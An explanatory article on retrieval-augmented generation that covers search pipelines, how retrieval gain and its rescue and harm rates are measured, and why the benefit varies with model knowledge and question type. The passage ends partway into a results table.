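# When retrieval improves or degrades language model answers, and why the gains differ by type of question

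## How retrieval-augmented answering works and how its effect is measured

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write text. Before the model answers, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model reads. The model can then draw on both these documents and its learned knowledge (which papers call parametric knowledge), which it stored during training in its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The documents can be newer than the training data, private, or more detailed.

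People usually add retrieval because a model's learned knowledge has gaps and ends at a certain date. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a client's files and yesterday's news as examples, and add that further training is expensive and can damage a model's existing abilities. But retrieved text can make a model answer incorrectly when it would have been right without it.

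### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone in an invented country asks a language model, "What do I need to renew my passport, and what does it cost?" The passport office raised its fee from 80 to 95 in the spring, after the model's training ended.

Before anyone asks a question, a developer collects the office's web pages and splits them into passages of perhaps a hundred words. The simplest method cuts the text after a fixed number of words, which is quick but can separate a rule from its exception. An encoder, a smaller neural network, then turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

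When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, compares that vector with the stored ones, and fetches the k closest passages, where k is often 5 or 10. This kind of search can match "renew my passport" to a page headed "Replacing an expiring travel document", but it is less reliable for form numbers, names and other exact strings. Keyword search, usually with the BM25 formula, handles those well because it scores passages by the words they share with the question, but it misses paraphrases. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings.

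A reranker, a slower model that reads the question and the candidate passages together, may then reorder the results. Vector search only compares lists of numbers that the encoder produced separately. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for each stage of such a pipeline. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant passages near the top of the first thirty. BM25 scored 0.35 and vector search 0.50. Merging vector search with a learned version of keyword search scored 0.60, and adding a reranker raised that to 0.65. The merging added little, since the learned keyword method scored almost 0.60 alone. These scores are based on human ratings for only 22 queries, so small differences between them mean little.

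Finally, the system builds a prompt from the question and the passages, and the model writes its answer. The search returns k passages even if none of them contains the answer. For the passport question, it might return a passage with the new fee and a page on first-time applications, which have a different fee, but nothing about photographs.

The method got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and attached a vector search to BART, a language model with 400 million weights. Their version was more intricate than most of today's. They trained the question encoder and BART together, and BART read each passage separately. In one variant the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ was a weighted sum over the fetched passages $z$:

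$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The weight $p(z \mid x)$ increases as the two vectors get closer. Most current systems leave the model unchanged and put all the passages in one prompt. The model still uses knowledge it learned in training when retrieval is on. On one test set in the 2020 results, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no fetched passage contained the answer.

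### Agentic search

A system that searches only once cannot fill in what that search missed. In agentic search, the model decides what to search for, what to open and when to stop. It might read the fee page, find no list of documents there, and search again for "passport renewal photos". Tang and colleagues define agentic search by who controls the steps, so a fixed program that searches three times for every question does not count.

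Both designs are in use. In its web search documentation, OpenAI describes an interface in which the model always retrieves before it answers. It also describes a newer one in which the model chooses whether to search, can open pages and look for text in them, and can refine its searches as it reads.

A model with more control over its search can find much better evidence. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports tests on BRIGHT, a set of difficult search problems, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 49.6% recall for the top-ranked result, compared with 8.41% for a single search. It used 2.6 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Answers can improve far less than the evidence does. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.2% of questions correctly as a search agent and 78.6% with a fixed file search. The two set-ups used different search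 tools, so the agent's freedom may not explain all of that difference.

### Retrieval gain and the fair test

A closed-book answer is the answer that the same model gives with no retrieved text. Retrieval gain is the difference in quality:

$$\text{gain} = \text{quality with retrieval} - \text{quality of the closed-book answer}$$

The gain from retrieval, measured as the score with retrieval minus the score without it, can be negative. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Dado, Carmel and Kurland, 2026) instead uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores, with a tiny constant added to each to avoid dividing by zero. The logarithm has the same sign as the difference, but its size is hard to interpret when answers are simply right or wrong, because the paper's constant would make every change from wrong to right count as about +27.6. With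 either measure, an average combines the questions retrieval helps with those it harms. The average gain in the paper's tests was positive even though retrieval worsened the answers to over 30% of the questions in one test set.

The definition specifies the same model because differences between models also affect scores. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Lewis and colleagues reported 44.5% for their BART-based retrieval system, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a closed-book model with some 27 times as many weights as BART and different training. The ten-point gap could therefore overstate or understate the effect of retrieval. Their comparison of BART with and without retrieval is much closer to fair. On a task of checking claims against Wikipedia, retrieval raised accuracy from 64.0% to 72.5%.

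Instructions, reasoning effort, answer length, scoring and permission to decline should also match across the systems being compared. *MC-Search* (2026) applied the same abstention rule to a single-fetch system and an agentic one. Some strong models often declined to answer when given a single retrieved item, which made their accuracy look higher than it was.

A comparison of answers with and without retrieval cannot hold prompt length constant, because retrieval makes the prompt longer. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew, even when irrelevant tokens were masked so that the model could not attend to them. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gives a convincing reason to discount the masking result, because masked text leaves long gaps between positions that never occur in training.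 With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, accuracy at finding a fact was 96–99% when the filler was visible and about 50% when it was masked. On a general knowledge exam, 4,096 tokens of visible filler lowered a small model's score only from 59.1% to 57.5%, while the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. The length of a few thousand tokens of ordinary prose therefore probably does little harm by itself, and the content of the passages is a more likely cause when retrieval makes answers worse.

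Tang and colleagues recommend a third run, in which the model gets "gold" evidence, meaning passages that people have already confirmed contain what the answer needs. If the model fails with the fetched passages but succeeds with the gold ones, the search is probably at fault. If it fails with both, better search won't help much. They also warn that the most popular test sets are based on public text older than the models being tested. A model may have already learned many of those answers, so retrieval may add less than it would with a company's private files.

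### Qualities that can move in opposite directions

"Quality" in the definition of gain can mean several things. *Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) distinguishes correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance and faithfulness to the retrieved text. Six qualities are useful for comparing answers with and without retrieval.

| Quality | Meaning | Usual score | What the score misses |
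|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The answer addresses the question | Rating by a person or a model | An answer can be on topic and false |
| Factuality | The statements are true | Comparison with a reference answer, or a check of each claim | References go out of date |
| Completeness | The answer includes the facts it needs | Share of a checklist of facts | Useful facts that nobody put on the list |
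| Consistency | The answer agrees with itself and stays the same when someone asks again | Agreement between repeated runs | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Source attribution | The cited passages support the statements | Share of citations or sentences with support | The source itself may be wrong |
| Abstention | The model declines, or asks for clarification, when it should | Right answers, wrong answers and refusals, each counted separately | Whether a refusal was any use to the person asking |

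In the passport example, suppose a good answer needs four facts: the form, the old passport, two photographs and the fee of 95. The closed-book answer is "Send the form, your old passport and two photographs, and pay 80." The answer with retrieval is "Fill in the renewal form and pay 95", with a link to the fee page. Retrieval raises factuality from three true statements out of four to two out of two, but lowers completeness from three of the four facts to two. A test that checks only the fee would count this as a win for retrieval, even though an applicant who followed the answer would have the application returned for missing photographs.

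An answer can also be well cited but incomplete. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) defines support as a precision score, the share of sentences that have good citations, and coverage as a recall score, the share of needed facts that appear with good citations. An answer consisting of one well-cited sentence gets full marks for support but very low marks for coverage. A correct citation also doesn't prove that retrieval helped, since, as Tang and colleagues point out, the model may have already known the answer and merely found a source for it. A better test is to remove the passage, or replace it with one that contradicts it, and see whether the answer changes.

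### Exact match, expert rating and model judges

Exact match gives a point if the answer is the same as the reference, or in looser versions contains it. It is easy to run and repeatable, but the strict version marks "93.5%" wrong when the reference is "93.5", an example given by Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. On 1,288 answers that they labelled by hand, exact match had a correlation of only 0.22 with human judgment, compared with 0.40 for F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, and 0.85 for the best of three model judges. The looser versions can accept bad answers, because an answer that contains the right year and three false statements still passes. Exact match may also overstate the gain from retrieval, because a model that copies its wording from a passage may match the reference more often even if its answers are no more correct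 or better explained.

Experts can catch all of this, but they are slow. In the track that Upadhyay and colleagues ran, trained assessors from the US standards institute NIST rated passages for 22 of the 105 queries, and for citations they checked only the first document cited for each sentence. Samples this small can miss a loss that affects one question in twenty.

Long answers are now most often judged by a language model, whose reliability depends on the task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and found that about 85% agreement with people on a popular set of paired answers corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 85% also excludes pairs that people called a tie, which probably makes agreement look higher. Judging items in a factual list is easier.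 In *ListQA* (2026), a model judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 3,313 items, a kappa of 0.79.

Norman and colleagues found that the judges had almost no preference for longer answers, a bias that used to be a serious problem. Two of the judges did strongly favor answers based on their position in the pair, even though they gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again. If the answer with retrieval always came first, this bias could produce a false gain or loss, so experimenters should run each pair in both orders. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) warns that a system under test can reproduce much of a checklist written by a similar model. Its completeness score then partly reflects its similarity to that model.

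### Types of question

What counts as a good answer, and what a document could add to it, depends on the question. The main types are:

- **Requests for information**, from a single fact (the passport fee) to a long explanation (why passports have chips). The model may lack the facts, and documents may hold them.
- **Questions with no good answer**, because they rest on a false premise, ask for something nobody knows, or are too vague. Abstention matters most here.
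- **Decision support and numerical estimates**, such as choosing a treatment or forecasting a price. Documents can supply evidence, but someone still has to weigh it.
- **Translation**, where the text to translate is already in the prompt. Retrieval can add specialist terms or earlier translations.
- **Reasoning and programming problems**, where the difficulty often lies in the working. A relevant theorem or a library's documentation may help; a page that shares only the problem's vocabulary probably won't.

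For the small models in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), retrieval helped on factual questions mostly when a passage supplied one specific name, number or year. For school arithmetic problems, however, the search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings that were rarely relevant to the steps of the calculation.

Suppose a test has 800 factual questions, on which retrieval raises the score by 10 percentage points, and 200 reasoning problems, on which it lowers it by 15. The average gain is 5 points, and a developer who sees only that number will turn retrieval on for everything. The average depends on the mix of questions, and the research literature also covers a particular mix. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025) sorted 128 highly cited studies by main subject in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They found that 27% dealt with knowledge-intensive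 tasks and another 16% with open-domain question answering, the areas where a missing fact is most likely to be the problem.

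## Why retrieval helps most where the model lacks the fact

When answers are graded as right or wrong, retrieval can raise a model's score only by correcting answers the model would otherwise have gotten wrong. It can also lower the score by making a right answer wrong. So the more questions a model can answer correctly on its own, the less retrieval can raise its score and the more it can lower it.

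### Rescues, harms and the break-even point

Call the closed-book accuracy $a$. The rescue rate $r$ is the share of questions wrong closed-book that become right with retrieval, and the harm rate $h$ is the share of questions right closed-book that become wrong. Of all the questions, a share $1-a$ starts out wrong, and retrieval repairs a fraction $r$ of those. A share $a$ starts out right, and retrieval spoils a fraction $h$ of those. Every other answer keeps its score, so

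$$\text{gain} = (1-a)\,r - a\,h = r - a\,(r+h)$$

If $r$ and $h$ stay fixed, this is a straight line that falls from $r$, for a model that knows none of the answers, to $-h$, for a model that knows them all. It crosses zero at $a = r/(r+h)$. Above that accuracy, retrieval lowers the score.

Suppose, for illustration, that retrieval corrects 30% of the answers a model would otherwise get wrong ($r$) and spoils 5% of those it would get right ($h$). On a 1,000-question test, a model with 60% closed-book accuracy gets 400 questions wrong, of which retrieval corrects 120, and 600 right, of which it spoils 30. The net gain is 90 questions, or 9 points. A model with 90% accuracy gets 100 wrong, of which retrieval corrects 30, and 900 right, of which it spoils 45, for a net loss of 1.5 points. The break-even accuracy is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. Retrieval can therefore make a strong model worse even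 when it is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

Chance inflates the measured rates of both rescues, where a wrong answer becomes right with retrieval, and harms, where a right answer becomes wrong. A model that is unsure of an answer may get it wrong in one run and right in the next even without retrieval, and a test with one run per condition would count that change as a rescue. These chance flips are equally likely in both directions, so on average they cancel out of the gain.

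### Why neither rate stays fixed

The rates depend on the search and on the model. In *IRB*, Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from Wikipedia articles from 2024 and 2025 and gave eight models five documents per question. They split the questions with valid premises by whether the model answered correctly without retrieval and whether the search found all the documents the question needed. The rates below come from their results and count a refusal as not right.

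| Model | Harm rate, documents found | Harm rate, documents missed | Rescue rate, documents found | Rescue rate, documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.1% | 12.1% | 84.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.6% | 31.1% | 87.7% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.6% | 23.1% | 87.0% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 22.2% | 82.3% | 40.2% |

A failed search raised the harm rate of every model here, but GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, lost far fewer right answers than GPT-4.1. Rescue rates after a failed search were surprisingly high. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents also contained the answer, or enough information for the model to work it out.

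GPT-5 was the best of these models closed-book, yet its rescue rate with the right documents was slightly lower than GPT-4.1 mini's. The difference is small and comes from a single run, but it's what one would expect if the questions a strong model still misses are the harder ones. Those questions are often harder for the search too, because a fact that few pages mention gives the model little to learn from and the search few passages to find. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that vector search is also systematically weak on rare entities (little-known people, places and works), and in *RPDR* (2026) keyword search did better on them than standard vector search.

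This can move the break-even point substantially. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model improves from 60% to 85% closed-book and that its rescue rate halves to 15% because the questions it still gets wrong are obscure. With the harm rate still at 5%, break-even drops to 75% and retrieval lowers accuracy by 2 points. But if the better model also ignores bad passages more reliably, and its harm rate falls to 1%, retrieval raises accuracy by 1.4 points. Whether retrieval still helps a strong model therefore depends on whether the rescue rate or the harm rate falls faster.

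Retrieval raised GPT-5's average accuracy on the valid-premise questions from about 39% to about 83%. Given harm rates between 3.1% and 12.1%, retrieval would stop raising accuracy once closed-book accuracy reached somewhere between 87% and 96%. The gain was smaller where closed-book accuracy was higher, as the formula predicts. Accuracy rose from 29.8% to 80.9% on culture and from 58.2% to 85.5% on science and technology. The document store was built around the sources that the Wikipedia articles cite, which made the search easy, so rescue rates on the open web are probably lower.

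### Rare entities and rare facts

Much of the research on missing knowledge uses a topic's popularity to predict whether a model has learned facts about it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, for this purpose. The paper drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into questions with templates such as "Who was the director of…?" It measured popularity by the monthly page views of the topic's Wikipedia article. It tested ten models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3, with and without one paragraph from Wikipedia.

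Increasing model size mostly improved answers about popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15% and the best GPT-3 model scored only 19%. Retrieval helped more than size on these questions, as a model with 2.7 billion parameters and a search system beat GPT-3 without retrieval. On questions about the most popular entities, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval.

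In the PopQA results with vector search, GPT-3 answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without retrieval. Retrieval rescued another 17%, which GPT-3 had answered wrongly without it, and harmed 10%, which GPT-3 had answered correctly. The remaining 49% were wrong either way. Closed-book accuracy was therefore 34%, the rescue rate was 17/66, or 26%, and the harm rate was 10/34, or 29%. Retrieval raised accuracy by 7 points, but at these rates it would lower accuracy wherever closed-book accuracy was above the break-even point of about 47%. Most of the harm came from passages that lacked the answer. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the rescued questions but only 14% of the harmed ones.

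Popularity of the entity is a crude measure, because a famous person's life includes many obscure facts. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called WiTQA to separate an entity's popularity from how often a particular kind of fact about it appears. It has 14,837 questions on 32 kinds of relation, each with a Wikipedia passage that supports the answer. One question, explained in Megagon Labs' *Deep Dive with WiTQA*, asks which magazine published the manga *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*. For each question, the dataset records how often any facts about the entity appear in Wikipedia and how often facts of the kind asked for appear (here, where *Nausicaä* was published).

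Maekawa and colleagues tested ten models, from one with 60 million weights to GPT-4, and gave each only the top passage. They split the questions at the median of each count and compared the models' closed-book accuracy with how often the top passage from a BM25 search contained the answer.

| Entity | Kind of fact about it | Result for the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | GPT models scored above 80% closed-book |
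| Rare | Common | Closed-book accuracy matched or beat the search |
| Common | Rare | Closed-book accuracy matched or beat the search, which found the answer less than 60% of the time |
| Rare | Rare | Even GPT models struggled, and the search did better |

In the third row, the search easily returns the wrong passage, because thousands of passages may mention a famous person and only one or two give the fact in question. When asked where George H. W. Bush studied, GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale. It then received a passage about the Bush presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, and changed its answer to Texas A&M.

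Using retrieval only when the counts were low improved accuracy by 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4. On PopQA, a similar rule based on page views raised GPT-3's accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

Much of this harm apparently came from weak search. In all four groups, two vector search systems already trained on questions about Wikipedia found the answer more often than the closed-book models gave it. The supporting passage helped every model, including GPT-4. Cautious replies also caused some of the harm. GPT models often replied that the passage did not contain the information, which was scored as wrong even if they could have answered from memory.

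### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

The PopQA and WiTQA results are dated, since the strongest models tested were GPT-3 and GPT-4, but an entity's popularity still affects how much newer models recall about it. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), entities were split into three groups by popularity, and GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts about the least popular group and 39% of those about the most popular. The share of its statements that were correct barely changed, at roughly 75–79%. No one seems to have fully repeated the PopQA experiment on models of this generation, comparing answers with and without retrieval at different levels of popularity.

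People used to assume that models fail on rare facts because they never stored them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and having it continue, or by asking a question right after that text. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking ordinary questions without the article, in two wordings and in both directions ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

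The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Between the most and least visited articles, Gemini 3 Pro's storage fell from 99.5% to 94.5%, while its recall of the stored facts fell from 84.6% to 63.3%. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which appears often in training data, so storage would presumably be lower for facts from obscure websites.

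When a current model seems to lack a fact, then, it often has the fact stored but cannot recall it. A retrieved passage can still help by supplying the answer, but so can reasoning. Thinking before answering let the models recover 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts. A comparison that does not let the closed-book model reason will therefore overstate what retrieval adds.

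### How the gain changes as models grow

*To Memorize or to Retrieve* studies the same question by training models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The researchers then gave each model nine tests of science, reasoning and general knowledge, along with the top five passages from document stores of different sizes. Some stores held text the model had never seen, and others held part of its training data.

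For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving text the model had already seen in training gave 72–92% of the benefit of retrieving new text. This is consistent with the results on recall. Most of the benefit came from having the information available, and whether the text was new mattered mainly for models with little training.

The researchers measured loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and fitted a formula for how much retrieval reduces it:

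$$\text{reduction in loss} = \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta\,m)}{n^{\delta}\;t^{\zeta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights in billions, $t$ is one-tenth of the number of training tokens per weight, and $m$ is the size of the document store in billions of tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted separately for each test. Subtracting the formula's result from the loss without retrieval gives the predicted loss with retrieval. Larger models benefit less if $\delta$ is positive, as do models with more training per weight if $\zeta$ is positive. Both constants were positive on seven of the nine tests. The exceptions were CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which mostly test everyday reasoning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, $\delta$ was 0.81, so a model ten times as large, with the same training per weight, would get about 15% of the benefit. For combinations of size and training left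 out of the fit, the formula's predictions had an average error of 6.3%.

Accuracy followed the opposite pattern. Larger models with more training gained more on all six multiple-choice tests for which the researchers could fit accuracy. A passage can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable option, and this often happened with small models. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, accuracy changed too little to fit.

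Retrieval brought modest gains on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA and almost none on school arithmetic or on predicting the last word of a story. In a typical success, the model was asked when the first Australian prime minister was elected, and a retrieved passage changed its answer from 1977 to 1901.

The reversal makes sense because a tiny model has many wrong answers to correct but can't make much use of the passages, so retrieval corrects few of them. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model with 7 billion weights knew only 18.5% of the answers and still lost about 3 points with retrieval. Retrieval corrected 8% of the model's wrong answers but made 51% of its right answers wrong. Those figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the search covered only about 2% of Wikipedia and the scoring required an exact match. Even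 so, when Pandey supplied a passage containing the answer, the model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had missed. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights averaged only 13.06 points on biomedical tests, and the best document collection added just 1.18.

### Recent events, local rules and private documents

Events after a model's training data ends are the clearest case of missing knowledge. GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024. Retrieval raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 81.4% on questions that Do and colleagues built from 2024 evidence, and from 30.4% to 83.5% on questions built from 2025 evidence. Accuracy with retrieval was nearly the same for both years, so the gain was 20 points larger for 2025 almost entirely because accuracy without retrieval was lower. GPT-5 could still answer some of the 2025 questions without retrieval, probably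 because new articles also describe older facts and some answers are easy to guess. Retrieval also narrowed the differences between the eight models tested, whose scores on the 2025 questions ranged from 5% to 30% without it and from 72% to 84% with it.

If a fact changed after training, as the passport fee did, the model has an outdated answer rather than no answer. Retrieval corrects it only if the model uses the passage instead of what it learned in training.

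Retrieval may add little to questions about local rules, because many of these rules are public and old enough to be in the training data. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) tested a model on 300 exam questions about Polish statutes. The model answered 278 correctly with no documents and 289 with retrieval. Retrieval corrected 21 of the 22 wrong answers but made 10 of the 278 right ones wrong, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When given the correct article of law directly, the model answered 283 correctly. Each question had three options, and the model could apparently eliminate the wrong ones without consulting the statute. A town hall's office hours, or a form that one district requires, would be a better example of local information that a model doesn't know.

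With private documents, such as a client's contract, closed-book accuracy on specific details should be close to zero, so retrieval has almost no correct answers to spoil and the gain is roughly equal to the rescue rate. But the formula treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike, and for a contract they are very different. A model with no documents can decline to give the notice period. Given the wrong contract, it may confidently state a wrong period, and the formula would not count this as a loss. In tests by Do and colleagues, when the search missed documents, GPT-5 declined to answer 26.5% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 18.1%.

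## Why evidence is harder to find for some questions than for others

Tests by Do and colleagues showed that models lose more of their right answers when the search misses documents that a question needs. How often this happens depends on the question. Some questions share few words with the page that answers them, some need several pages, and some ask for something that no page in the collection contains.

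### Similarity and usefulness

A search system ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, which mostly shows that they are on the same topic. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page explaining what a 404 error is and what causes it matches the question well but never mentions a laboratory.

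The passage that answers a question can also share few words with it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses the example "When was Parasite's director born?" The passage with the answer says that Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969, but contains neither the film's title nor the word "director". A passage about the film's awards contains the title but doesn't help answer the question.

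Chen and colleagues also tested how well counting the words a question shares with a passage indicates whether the passage answers it. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this method picked the answerable one in 99.3% of pairs when the other question was unrelated to the passage. When people had written the unanswerable question about the same passage, the method was correct in only 57.3% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Counting shared words therefore helps exclude passages on the wrong topic, but hardly helps identify which passages on the right topic contain the answer.

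Real systems also retrieve passages that are similar to the question but don't fully answer it. Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, examined 135 questions on Mexican financial regulation for which the search had returned at least one passage above a similarity threshold. For 35 of them, the passages lacked some or all of the facts needed. An earlier change to the system had raised the number of questions with a passage above the threshold from 25 to 44 out of 50, but the number whose passages contained an answer rose by one.

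Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used five standard estimates of relevance to try to predict the gain from retrieval for an 8-billion-parameter model. With two passages per question, no estimate's correlation with the gain was much above 0.2. Part of the reason is that a passage's relevance doesn't depend on what the model can already answer without it.

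### Precision, coverage and complete misses

Three measures describe what a search returns in its top $k$ passages:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{useful passages among the } k}{k} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{needed facts found}}{\text{needed facts}}$$

The third is the miss rate, the share of questions for which none of the $k$ passages is useful. Papers often call coverage "recall", and many count documents or whole questions instead of facts.

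The passport question needs four facts: the form, the old passport, the photographs and the fee. Suppose the top five passages include one that names the form, one that gives the new fee, and three about lost passports and first-time applications. Precision is 2/5, or 40%, and coverage is 2/4, or 50%. If the next five include one on photographs and four useless ones, precision across all ten falls to 30% and coverage rises to 75%. If the top five contain nothing useful for 6 of 100 such questions, the miss rate is 6%.

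Fetching more passages usually increases coverage but lowers precision, and each extra passage tends to add less than the one before. In *CRAG*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) estimated that the first five web pages contained the answer for about 69% of their questions and the first fifty for 85%. The extra pages help only if the part with the answer reaches the model. For over 30% of the questions, the pages contained the answer but that part did not fit in the prompt.

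One document that matches the question can help a model more than several that are only likely to be relevant. On the clinical questions in *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored about 56 without retrieval, 77.0 with the top report from a keyword search, and at most 82.2 with more reports. It scored 89.8 with the one report that people had matched to the question.

### How the number of facts changes the odds

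If a search finds each needed fact with probability $p$, independently of the others, it finds all $n$ of them with probability $p^n$. The table uses $p = 0.8$.

| Type of question | Example | Facts needed | Chance of finding all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | What does a passport cost? | 1 | 80% |
| Comparison | Does a passport cost more than an identity card? | 2 | 64% |
| Multi-step | When was *Parasite*'s director born? | 2 | 64% at best |
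| List | What do I need to renew my passport? | 4 | 41% |
| "Why" | Why do passports have chips? | No fixed number | Depends on the answer wanted |

Average coverage is 80% in each of the first four rows, so a developer who looks only at that number will not notice the problem. To find all four facts 80% of the time, the search would have to find each one about 95% of the time. If it finds each one 80% of the time, it misses all four only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). When the search fails on a question with many parts, it usually still finds evidence for some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that a model should then decline some parts of the question and answer the others.

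Checking passages one at a time can easily overlook a gap in the evidence. *SURE-RAG* (2026) judges sufficiency across the whole set of passages, because a set that lacks one necessary step will still pass a check based on its most promising passage.

Facts are rarely independent, though. If one page lists everything an applicant needs, a search that finds the page has all four facts, so the chance of finding them all stays near 80%. Comparisons are often fairly easy because the question names both things and the system can search for each. A multi-step question is harder than the formula suggests because the question doesn't name what the second search has to find. Lists have the added difficulty that nobody knows in advance how many items there are, so an incomplete list looks finished.

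"Why" questions have no fixed set of facts that an answer must include. An explanation of why passports have chips might cover forgery and automatic border gates, and an answer with only one of these is still somewhat useful. But the best page may be a history of forged passports that doesn't contain the question, and a similarity-based search could easily rank it below a page that contains the question and a bad answer.

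### Results by type of question

Yang and colleagues built the CRAG benchmark to compare types of question. It has 4,409 questions of eight types, including simple facts, comparisons, lists, totals, multi-step questions and questions that need calculation after the facts are found. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero.

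The best model tested, GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024, answered 33.5% of questions correctly without retrieval and 43.6% with fifty web pages and a structured database. Wrong answers rose from 13.5% to 30.1%, so the main score fell from 20.0 to 13.4. With retrieval, simple systems like this one scored especially low on lists, questions needing calculation and questions with a false premise. Five commercial products, including Copilot Pro and ChatGPT Plus, did much better on lists and false premises but remained weak on totals, multi-step questions and calculation. Yang and colleagues attribute this remaining weakness to difficulty with reasoning, but incomplete evidence could produce the same pattern, since totals and multi-step questions need several facts.

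In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), the search found 87–88% of the evidence for comparison questions and 78–81% for questions that chain facts together. Yet comparison questions had lower answer scores, 0.29 for yes-or-no versions and 0.39 for others, against 0.32 and 0.48 for chained questions. Much of the trouble with comparisons therefore probably comes from what the model does after the search.

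Scattered evidence seems to make chained questions harder to answer. *IndexRAG* (2026) describes a system that links facts from different documents before anyone asks a question, and stores the links as extra passages. This raised scores by 5.7 points on chained questions and 1.4 on comparisons. It added only 0.2 on questions that need two chains before the comparison, because a link usually covered just one of them.

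*CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends CRAG to questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses, such as whether a product on a shelf is cheaper online. To answer these, the search must first identify the object. The image collection included 93.4% of the objects asked about, but searching with the whole photograph found only 51.9% of them, and cropping the photograph by hand increased this to only 58.0%. With straightforward retrieval, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 37% to 50%.

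### The Sufficient Context study

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate failures of search from failures of the model. They call a set of passages sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not assume a connection that none of them states. For example, knowing only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

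This definition doesn't need a reference answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. For the same reason, false or outdated text can count as sufficient, such as a page with the old passport fee of 80.

Annotators labelled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of question and text according to whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with them on 93% of the pairs. Checking only whether the text contained the reference answer agreed with them on 81%. Joren and colleagues then used Gemini to label three standard test sets. The text was sufficient for 77% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had chosen the pages by hand, but for only about 45% in MuSiQue and 44% in HotpotQA, which have many multi-step questions.

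These are the results on the 115 hand-labelled pairs, as percentages of right answers, refusals and wrong answers:

| Model | Sufficient text: right / declined / wrong | Insufficient text: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
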